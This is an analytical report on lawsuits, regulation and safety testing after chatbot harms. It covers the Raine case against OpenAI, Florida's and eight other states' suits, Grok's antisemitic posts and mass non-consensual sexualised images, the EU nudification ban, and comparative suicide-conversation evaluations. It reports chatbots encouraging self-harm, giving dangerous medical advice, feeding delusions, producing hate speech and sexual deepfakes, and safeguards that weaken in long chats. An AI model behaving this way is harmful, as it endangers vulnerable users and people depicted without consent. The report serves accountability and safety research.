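The family has to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, not that it was the only one. A defendant usually can't escape liability because the person it harmed was already vulnerable, but Adam's history could still help OpenAI if a jury concludes from it that he would have died anyway.

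OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot, TechSpot reported. The company's terms of use prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm and told them not to rely on ChatGPT as their sole source of truth. This argument looks like the weakest part of the defence. A manufacturer generally has to allow for misuse it can foresee, and OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users. California also lets minors cancel most contracts. The terms might count for more against an adult who had deliberately worked around the safeguards.

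In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats without context. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal. By December 17 the Raines had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, leaving the court to decide what to release. The transcripts would show what ChatGPT wrote immediately after each referral, which matters to both accounts.

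No jury has heard the Raines' case. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that the court had coordinated several similar suits into one California proceeding. Coordination lets one judge handle related suits and decide common questions once, such as whether ChatGPT counts as a product. The judge need not follow the Florida ruling that let Megan Garcia treat Character.AI as a product. Each plaintiff must still prove what ChatGPT did in his or her own case.

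### From one family to dozens of plaintiffs

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. They accused the company of releasing GPT-4o without adequate attention to safety, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Four concerned people who had died by suicide. The other three plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had fed delusions or caused a breakdown. One of them was Jacob Irwin, the plaintiff in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). A living plaintiff can testify, and the jury doesn't have to determine why someone died by suicide.

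Later plaintiffs have blamed ChatGPT for different kinds of harm. One woman sued over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued in late October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed her schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. OpenAI's argument that a user broke its rules on self-harm would not help it against a claim about medical advice.

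On October 16, 2026, the group behind the Garcia and Irwin suits announced three more. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after about three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), the conversations convinced him that life was suffering, and he had no history of mental illness. If the evidence supports that, OpenAI will not be able to cite earlier risk factors as it did with Adam. The plaintiffs in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering. Tech Justice Law expects all three suits to join the coordinated proceeding.

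### Florida's suit

A state that sues for deception has an easier task than a bereaved family because it must prove only that the company made claims likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, not why a particular person died. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI on this basis. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), filed on June 1, names both OpenAI and Altman personally and contains ten counts.

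Four of the counts rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which Garcia also used against Character Technologies. The rest are negligence, gross negligence, two product liability claims, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, an old doctrine about harm to a whole community that states have used against opioid makers.

In its deception case, Florida challenges OpenAI's advertised claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". The state alleges that children can readily get harmful material from ChatGPT, including tips on eating disorders and violence, and that features that imitate human feeling encourage compulsive use. It also objects to advertisements that present ChatGPT as able to run a farm or manage a person's healthcare without mentioning that it makes mistakes.

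In one count, Florida argues that violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law, is unfair under state law. The act requires an online service to get a parent's verifiable consent before knowingly collecting personal data from a child under 13. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. The complaint disclaims every federal claim, which should make it harder for OpenAI to move the case to a federal court.

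Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from collecting young children's data without parental consent and from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. It also seeks damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Ten thousand violations would bring penalties of at most $100 million, about 0.01% of the value Florida puts on the company.

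The order on misrepresentation might change less than it appears to, because OpenAI could comply by toning down its advertising and adding warnings, without changing ChatGPT's replies to teenagers. The data order would have more effect, because OpenAI would need a way to find out which users are under 13. To change the conversations themselves, Florida has to rely mainly on its broader request that the court prohibit the unfair practices it describes, but courts tend to be wary of orders that amount to telling a defendant to obey the law.

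### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The same article notes that this kind of consumer-protection suit had already won $942 million from Meta, although 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against it.

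Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The main allegation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and reinforcing delusions. The states also allege that OpenAI created a false impression of safety through its age ratings for the app and an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. A second allegation is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

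The eight suits allege violations of state consumer-protection laws. Montana also sues under its privacy law, and Iowa's suit includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT and stronger protection for users, along with penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. That request has little to do with what a chatbot tells a child. A county judge would find no obvious standard in consumer-protection law for deciding whether a model is aligned, and the restriction would not stop other laboratories from developing self-improving models.

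### How an injunction differs from a regulation

An injunction is a court order that requires a party to do something or stop doing it. If a company disobeys one, the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it. A judge normally issues an injunction only after a plaintiff proves a violation or the company agrees to the order in a settlement, and the order should go no further than is needed to remedy the violation. A legislature or an agency can write a regulation without proving that anyone broke the law, and it can hear from competitors and outside experts first.

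If Iowa won an order requiring OpenAI to verify its users' ages, a 14-year-old in Des Moines who failed the check could still use a competitor's chatbot. The competitor might add its own check for fear of being sued next, but the order would not require it to.

*Litigation Case Study*, from the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, is more hopeful and argues that precedents set in the Raine case could affect all AI products. That would take a ruling from an appeals court, and the Character.AI cases settled before producing one. A wealthy defendant has even more freedom to settle the cases it expects to lose and appeal the ones it expects to win.

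OpenAI's size makes an order against it unusually valuable. The company reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so a safeguard imposed on ChatGPT alone could protect more people than a statute that covered every small companion app but exempted general assistants. OpenAI might also apply one state's order across the country, because a separate version of ChatGPT for Idaho would be inconvenient to maintain. With cases in nine state courts, however, it could face conflicting orders. One judge might require it to check every user's age, while another limited the personal data it could collect to do so.

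Litigation also takes years, while OpenAI replaces its models every few months. An order that described GPT-4o's faults precisely enough to be enforceable might barely apply to the model people were using when a judge signed it. Regulations go out of date too, but an agency can usually amend them without proving a new violation against each company.

In its response to the eight states, OpenAI asked for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Any defendant facing penalties now would prefer a rule for everyone later, so OpenAI gives up little by asking. But the request is consistent with its support for Adam's Law, California's 2026 chatbot bill.

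### What OpenAI changed

| Date | Change to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Parental controls let a parent link an account to a teenager's, limit some features and receive an alert about signs of serious distress. |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updated its default model to recognize distress better and direct people towards help. |
| January 2026 | Age prediction began to estimate which accounts belong to people under 18 and apply stricter settings to them. |
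| February 2026 | OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It also announced a "trusted contact" feature, through which adults could choose someone to notify if they seemed to need support. |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens brought together stronger safeguards and parental controls. |

OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued, sooner than any court could have ordered them. The lawsuit was probably part of the reason, but OpenAI was also facing a federal inquiry and a California bill on companion chatbots. It may already have been working on some of the measures.

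The changes partly match what the Raines asked for, but they are weaker. The family wants age verification, while OpenAI's age prediction has the same weakness as Character.AI's age estimates. The alerts reach only parents who have linked their accounts, and a parent who thinks a child is using ChatGPT for chemistry homework has little reason to link them. Adam's parents say they learned what he had been confiding in ChatGPT only when they searched his devices after his death. The changes in the table do not include an outside audit.

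In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups may overlap.

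These numbers do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Many people have suicidal thoughts, and among so many users some will inevitably tell a chatbot. The estimates also depend on OpenAI's own method for detecting rare and ambiguous signals, which it warned were hard to measure. Even so, they could hurt the company in court, because after estimating that more than a million people a week had such conversations with ChatGPT, it would have difficulty arguing that later ones were unforeseeable.

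OpenAI also reported that its updated model met the company's standard for a good reply in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be applied directly to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. OpenAI wrote the standard and graded the results itself, so the independent monitor the Raines requested would provide an outside check that none of the company's product changes has supplied.

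## Two Grok incidents with different outcomes: antisemitic posts and sexualised images

xAI's chatbot Grok caused two international scandals within about six months. After the antisemitic posts of July 2025, xAI apologized and changed its software, and most of the governments that reacted did little more than complain. The sexualised images of the following winter brought blocks, investigations and lawsuits against the company, and they helped to produce an EU ban that binds every provider. The developer was the same both times, so its wealth, its owner and its reputation can't explain the difference.

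### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Grok has an account on X and replies publicly to anyone who tags it. On May 14, 2025, it began answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without a review.

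Musk announced on July 4 that Grok had improved "significantly", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, and over that weekend xAI added the instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders could see this change because the instruction was published. xAI made a less visible change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when it updated code that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update unexpectedly brought back discarded instructions.

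On July 8 Grok treated a Jewish surname as a sign of hatred towards white people, recommended Hitler to deal with it, and called itself "MechaHitler". It also wrote violent sexual scenarios about Will Stancil, a policy researcher in Minnesota, who said publicly he was willing to sue. The faulty update was live for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that xAI froze Grok's X account that evening, although people could still talk to the chatbot privately.

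xAI's apology followed on July 12. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) gives most of its wording. The company blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot" and described this as independent of the language model underneath. On the same day Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is that same underlying language model, so Musk had blamed the part of the system that his company had just cleared.

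### How instructions and users' posts could produce the replies

When somebody tags Grok, xAI's software combines the system prompt, the posts in the conversation and the user's question into a single text. The model then writes a plausible continuation. Its instructions strongly affect whether it assesses the claims in an extremist post or copies the post's style.

One of the discarded instructions, quoted by Storyboard18, told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response." Another described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people. eWeek reports that the instructions also told it to be "extremely skeptical" and to reject mainstream authority and media. A reply that matches the tone of an antisemitic post will tend to be antisemitic, and these instructions did little to steer Grok away from such replies.

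Grok's own replies could make matters worse. Each reply became part of the conversation, so the next time someone tagged Grok there, the model received its earlier remark as more text to match. Users who noticed this could steer Grok on purpose, which Musk emphasized when he called it too compliant.

However, the quoted instructions do not mention Jews or Hitler. The model must have learned that material in training, and any later training by xAI did not stop the model from using it when instructed to be blunt. xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the model is therefore too strong. The two explanations are compatible if the code update explains why the replies changed that day and the model explains why they could become so extreme.

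Outsiders can't settle how much the prompt and the model's training each contributed to the antisemitic posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* called the company's explanation "a flimsy excuse" and noted that xAI had published its prompts but very little about its training data or methods. The revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, but only if empirical evidence supported them. xAI did admit to a fault in the model in a related case. Grok 4, released the day after the posts, looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes a note in the updated prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works."

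The main cause affects whether a general rule would make sense. If it was a stray block of old instructions, the fault was specific to xAI, and a legislature could regulate little beyond how companies test their updates. If it was the model, every developer that trains on text from the internet could have a similar problem.

### What governments did about the posts

Turkey acted fastest. On July 9 an Ankara court ordered a block on Grok replies that had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. The order was binding, but it covered only certain content from one chatbot and did not address antisemitism.

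Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report xAI to the European Commission after Grok posted abuse about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. The Commission said it was taking the matter seriously and was in contact with X. It was already investigating X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Members of the US Congress from both parties wrote to Musk to ask how the posts had happened, but such a letter doesn't oblige a company to do anything.

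On July 14, six days after the posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic and Google received similar contracts the same day, and OpenAI had received one in June. The department was buying from most of the leading American developers, so the award was hardly an endorsement of Grok's conduct, but the posts had not led the department to exclude xAI. Wired later reported that the posts had derailed a separate plan to offer Grok to federal agencies, but the government signed such a deal with xAI in September.

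The July posts appear to have led to no general rule, although three measures were adopted or took effect soon afterwards. On July 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gave as an example a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which critics had attacked Google's Gemini for doing in 2024. The EU's duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models began to apply on August 2, but under a law enacted the year before. California passed its companion-chatbot law that September in response to chatbots' effects on vulnerable users, and it is doubtful whether the law covers public replies on X.

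### Counting the sexualised images

xAI made Grok's image editing available to all X users in December 2025. People could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest exploded after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

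Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues did so for the *New York Times*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample and scaled up the result. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) uses images collected slightly earlier and reports shares without estimating a total.

| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Result |
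|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from January 1–7. Two AI models sorted them, and people checked a selection. | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 from an 11-day period that began on December 29. An AI model sorted them. | Adults or children in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or coated in suggestive fluid | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
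| AI Forensics | 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53%, of whom 81% were women |

The figures differ mostly because of their definitions. The *Times* counted only women and meant its figure to be conservative, while the Center included men and children and counted ordinary swimwear. According to Red Hot Cyber, the Center's sorting model scored 95% on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, so misclassification is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

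The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, checked them by hand, and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone could put the true number anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes at least 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material. This goes beyond the evidence because the Center's definition included children in swimwear, and not every such picture would legally count as abuse material.

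Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center also did not check whether the people shown had agreed to the edits. Some users were surely editing their own pictures, but AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that self-portraits were a small minority. Even if only a tenth of the Center's 3 million images were made without consent, that would be 300,000 in 11 days. By comparison, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

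### Restrictions, blocks and investigations

xAI's first restriction, on January 8 or 9, limited image creation through Grok's X account to paying users. About a week later X said it would stop anyone from using the account to create images of real people in revealing clothing. The measures had a clear effect there. In an update, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by January 13–14. A company that could achieve this within two weeks of an outcry could presumably have done so before launch.

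The restrictions didn't initially apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make more explicit pictures than on X, including full nudity. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

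Governments reacted much more strongly than in July. In January, Indonesia blocked Grok for about three weeks and Malaysia for less than two, and authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Ofcom, the British regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission opened a case under the DSA, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, even though xAI had built it into X.

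Regulators had imposed few visible penalties under these powers by December 2026. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the DSA a year earlier, but that decision came before the surge of images and concerned other matters, such as the platform's misleading blue check marks. The Commission had not yet decided the Grok case, and no regulator elsewhere appears to have fined the company over the images.

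In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026 under their consumer-protection laws. The defendants include X, SpaceX and SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that now runs Grok. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that Virginia accuses them of removing standard safeguards and advertising a "spicy mode" to attract users. SpaceXSI replied that it had promptly tightened its protections once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

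The company has also tried to shift blame onto its users in court. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as the first of its kind. Even if the man is at fault for deliberately making illegal images, xAI could also be liable if it didn't take reasonable care to stop him.

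### The EU ban on nudification

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. From December 2, 2026, the amended Act prohibits AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material.

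A provider breaks the law if it puts a system on the EU market for either purpose. It can also break the law with a general image tool if the forbidden material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Without this clause, the ban would have covered specialist nudification apps but probably not Grok, which xAI could describe as a general chatbot that people had misused. The clause also extends the ban to rivals whose tools have never caused a scandal.

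The ban meets every test of a general rule. It would remain in force if xAI closed. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Yet the ban probably misses many of the pictures that caused the outcry. The law's recitals, which explain its purpose and guide its interpretation, limit intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and the ban excludes partial nudity that reveals none of these. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, the request Grok became known for, therefore seems to be lawful under the AI Act even if it humiliates her, although other laws might help her. Not all of the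 3 million images counted by the Center for Countering Digital Hate would fall under the EU ban.

Specialist apps have not disappeared either. On the first day of the ban, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. In tests of ten sites with an AI-generated photograph of a woman, none rejected the photograph for its content and six produced a nude image for free. Because the woman did not exist, the tests don't prove that the sites broke the law, but they suggest that a checkbox asking whether the subject has consented would probably not protect a real person.

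At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, which is the name of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. xAI can add a filter to Grok for every user at once, but a developer has much less control over how people use a model they can download. The recitals allow for this difference by making the assessment of corrective measures depend on how the provider released the system.

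Vergnolle questions whether new prohibitions are better than enforcing existing ones vigorously. X's risk reports support this point, because the DSA already required X to consider such harms. But the DSA's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, and a small nudification site can do serious damage with a few thousand visitors. The Commission is using both laws. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google, Apple and Meta under the DSA what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services.

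### How far Grok caused the ban

The timing is the best evidence that Grok influenced the push for an EU ban on nudification apps. The Commission's omnibus proposal of November 2025 aimed to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act and contained no such ban. On January 15, 2026, after the Grok backlash, 57 members of the European Parliament called for one, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The idea still needed support, because the lead members left it out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. Ireland backed a prohibition in comments to the other member states in February.

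Support then grew quickly. *EU, apps that “strip” people are under scrutiny* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026) reports that two parliamentary committees adopted the ban on March 18 by 101 votes to 9, and the full Parliament backed it later that month by 569 to 45. Parliament and the member states agreed on the law in May. The final vote in June was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (Brussels Signal, 2026). Members were voting on the whole package, including its unpopular delays, so the abstentions are weak evidence of what they thought of the ban.

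The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* calls the prohibition "direct fallout from the Grok scandal," which is a little too simple. Specialist nudification apps had been spreading for years, and heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps* says members were also reacting to the case of Collien Fernandes, a German television presenter. The law's recitals describe a general proliferation of such apps without naming Grok, though legislators rarely name the company that prompted them to act.

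The omnibus also mattered because Parliament was already using it to amend the AI Act and had to finish before August 2026, when the duties it postponed would otherwise have started to apply. A separate bill on nudification could have taken years. If Grok's images had appeared a year later, the same anger might have led to a resolution instead of a law.

Grok's sexualised images therefore probably explain why the EU acted in 2026, and perhaps why the ban covers general chatbots as well as specialist apps. It is harder to know whether the EU would eventually have banned nudification apps without them, but the Commission has to review the AI Act's list of prohibited practices every year, so there would have been other opportunities.

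In Britain, too, the scandal accelerated existing plans. The government had announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025, shortly before the surge. Parliament had passed an offence of creating intimate images without consent earlier that year, and in January 2026 ministers promised to bring it into force quickly. The main US federal statute on such images, the Take It Down Act, dates from May 2025, so it was not a response to Grok's pictures. It makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't require developers to build safer tools.

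### Why the outcomes differed

Victims of the sexualised images could recognise themselves. A woman who finds an altered photograph of herself can complain to the police, sue, or describe the experience to a parliamentary committee. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, defended the ban on these grounds in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, saying of the apps, "They impact real people, overwhelmingly women". Most of the July posts abused Jews as a group, so no particular person had an obvious claim. Some targeted individuals, such as Stancil and Tusk, but they obtained no new rule. Still, the one binding order of July 2025, in Turkey, mainly protected two named men, which suggests that identifiable victims may have mattered.

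Legislators also had less to decide about the images than about the posts. Sexual images of children are a crime almost everywhere, and many countries already punished people who made or shared intimate images of adults without consent. Legislators still had to decide whether to hold the maker of the tool responsible too. The Star's *EU moves to ban AI that creates nonconsensual sexual images* (2026) describes the ban as the first EU measure of its kind to target AI platforms as well as their users. Governments agree much less about hateful speech, so they would have to settle what counts as hateful before making a rule against chatbots that produce it.

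In the United States, the First Amendment protects most hateful speech, including praise of Hitler. Judge Conway left open in the Character.AI case whether a chatbot's output has the same protection, but a statute that banned chatbots from expressing certain opinions would face an immediate challenge. The First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children.

This explanation works less well in Europe, where several countries punish hateful speech. When Grok produced Holocaust denial in French in November 2025, Paris prosecutors added it to a criminal investigation of X. British law also requires platforms to deal with illegal hatred, and The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom was still dissatisfied with how X handled such content in October. European governments could have legislated against antisemitic chatbots,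 but they had less reason to because they already had laws against some of the same speech.

AI Forensics' first report on the images, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found that Grok was also producing Nazi and Islamic State images, some of them illegal. Both kinds of material appeared in the same weeks and were publicized by the same researchers, but the EU wrote a new prohibition only for the sexual kind. This suggests that the type of harm mattered, although the sexual images were far more numerous, which could account for some of the difference.

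How long each incident lasted probably also affected the outcome. xAI withdrew the faulty instructions after 16 hours, before any legislature could have held a hearing. In January it first limited the feature to paying customers, which let critics say it was charging for abuse, and then introduced stricter rules that did not cover the app and website. Each partial measure gave legislators another reason to doubt that xAI would solve the problem by itself.

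Regulators also had an existing category of products to target, because nudification apps were a recognizable business before Grok's images appeared. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* argued that the problem on X went much further than Grok. A ban could therefore be general from the start. The antisemitic posts had no comparable product category, because nobody sells chatbots designed to praise Hitler, so a law against such output would have to apply to every general assistant.

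Such a law would be hard to write. The EU could define the images it banned largely by listing body parts and adding a test of consent, and a company can train a filter to recognize most of those images. But antisemitism often depends on context and insinuation, such as a remark about a surname. A filter strict enough to catch every instance would also block a history teacher who asked a chatbot to explain Nazi propaganda.

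## Whether the faults were peculiar to the firm blamed

Blaming one developer for a harm implies that its competitors' products would not have done the same. That is true if the fault came from something only that developer chose or neglected, but not if several companies use the same design and it fails in the same way at each of them. A lawsuit against one company can correct only the first kind of fault.

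The most direct way to tell whether a fault is shared or peculiar to one company is to give the same prompts to several companies' products. Similar failure rates suggest a shared fault, as do comparable incidents at competitors. A much higher failure rate in one product suggests a peculiar fault, as does a change inside the company just before the harm, such as xAI's edit to Grok's instructions. Often a fault is partly shared and partly peculiar, because companies can start with the same weakness and take very different amounts of care to control it.

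Sewell Setzer died in February 2024 and Adam Raine in April 2025, but the best tests comparing chatbots come from 2026, after the companies had replaced their models and added safeguards. These tests are good evidence of which weaknesses the industry shares now, but much weaker evidence of how another chatbot would have answered either boy.

### One simulated crisis, six products

Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, and the research group FAR.AI ran the closest thing to a fair comparison. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of six products between May and July 2026. A language model played six invented people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, first thinking about suicide and then planning it. Each of the 960 conversations ran for 20 turns. A second model, GPT-5.4, flagged nine kinds of harmful reply,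 such as endorsing a user's hopeless beliefs or drawing the user away from other people. The researchers counted five or more flags in a conversation as sustained harm.

Character.AI reached that level in 85% to 92.5% of conversations, depending on the character. Grok 4.3 reached it in 82.5% and Replika, another companion app, in 76.7%. The rate was 35.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 10% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

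Of the three Character.AI characters tested, "Best Friend" did almost as badly as the bully, so the poor results were not due only to the inclusion of a bully. Character.AI had already closed open-ended chat to minors by then, so the teenage personas represent children whom its age estimates fail to identify as minors.

These results support both sides of the argument. GPT-5.5 and Claude each gave at least one harmful reply in nearly half their conversations, so no company had eliminated the problem. But Character.AI's rate of sustained harm was at least five times GPT-5.5's, a gap large enough to show that safer designs were available. Grok's score is unusual for a product that xAI sells as a general assistant. It recognized the crisis in 85% of conversations but still gave harmful replies.

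Using an OpenAI model as the judge might have favored GPT-5.5, although Claude still scored slightly better. A different kind of test produced a different ranking. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026), Cantor, Huang and colleagues put 30 standalone questions about suicide to five companies' models in March 2026. They asked each question 100 times through the consumer product and 100 times through the API, which other businesses use to build on a model. Claude answered directly most often, 78.1% of the time, and Grok least often, 64.5% of the time. A direct answer isn't necessarily bad, since some questions were requests for statistics or for advice on coping with suicidal thoughts.

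Cantor and colleagues found that the models directly answered 24.8% of the questions clinicians had rated most dangerous when asked through the API, but only 4.6% when asked through the companies' own products. Much of a chatbot's safety therefore seems to come from the filters and instructions a company adds around the model. Products from two companies can have quite different faults even if they use the same model.

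### Longer conversations

Adam Raine's parents blame safeguards that weakened as conversations went on, a weakness OpenAI has acknowledged. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, looked for a related weakness in six models from five developers. With three mental-health support workers, they wrote a 21-message conversation about everyday matters, such as what to cook, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They put all five signs in the last message in one version and scattered them through the conversation in the other. Two of the support workers defined the weakest acceptable reply.

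| Model | Liao and colleagues, May–July 2026: conversations with sustained harm | Peart and colleagues, June–July 2026: acceptable replies, signs together | The same test, signs scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 85–92.5% | — | — |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 41% | 3% |
| Replika | 76.7% | — | — |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | — | — |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 59% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 68% | 59% |
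| Claude Opus 5 | — | 97% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 | — | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | — | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 was among the safest models when a user described a crisis openly, but did as badly as Grok when the user only hinted at one. Models from four of the five developers had this weakness to almost the same degree. Anthropic's models had a much milder form of it, and Peart and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a choice. Under Anthropic's published guidelines, Claude should offer information a user would want but hasn't asked for, while under OpenAI's, its models should never override what the user requested. The researchers could not show that the guidelines caused the difference. An Anthropic model graded the replies, although one of the researchers checked 80 of them and mostly agreed with its grades.

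The test resembles Adam's use of ChatGPT in that he began with homework. But none of the scattered signs in the test amounted to a crisis, whereas Adam allegedly wrote about suicide openly and often. Peart and colleagues cite some evidence on such conversations from closer to the time. According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude Opus 4.1, released about four months after Adam died, responded appropriately in 56% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its successor, Opus 4.5, scored 86%. So a leading competitor of ChatGPT was also failing often in 2025, by Anthropic's own standard.

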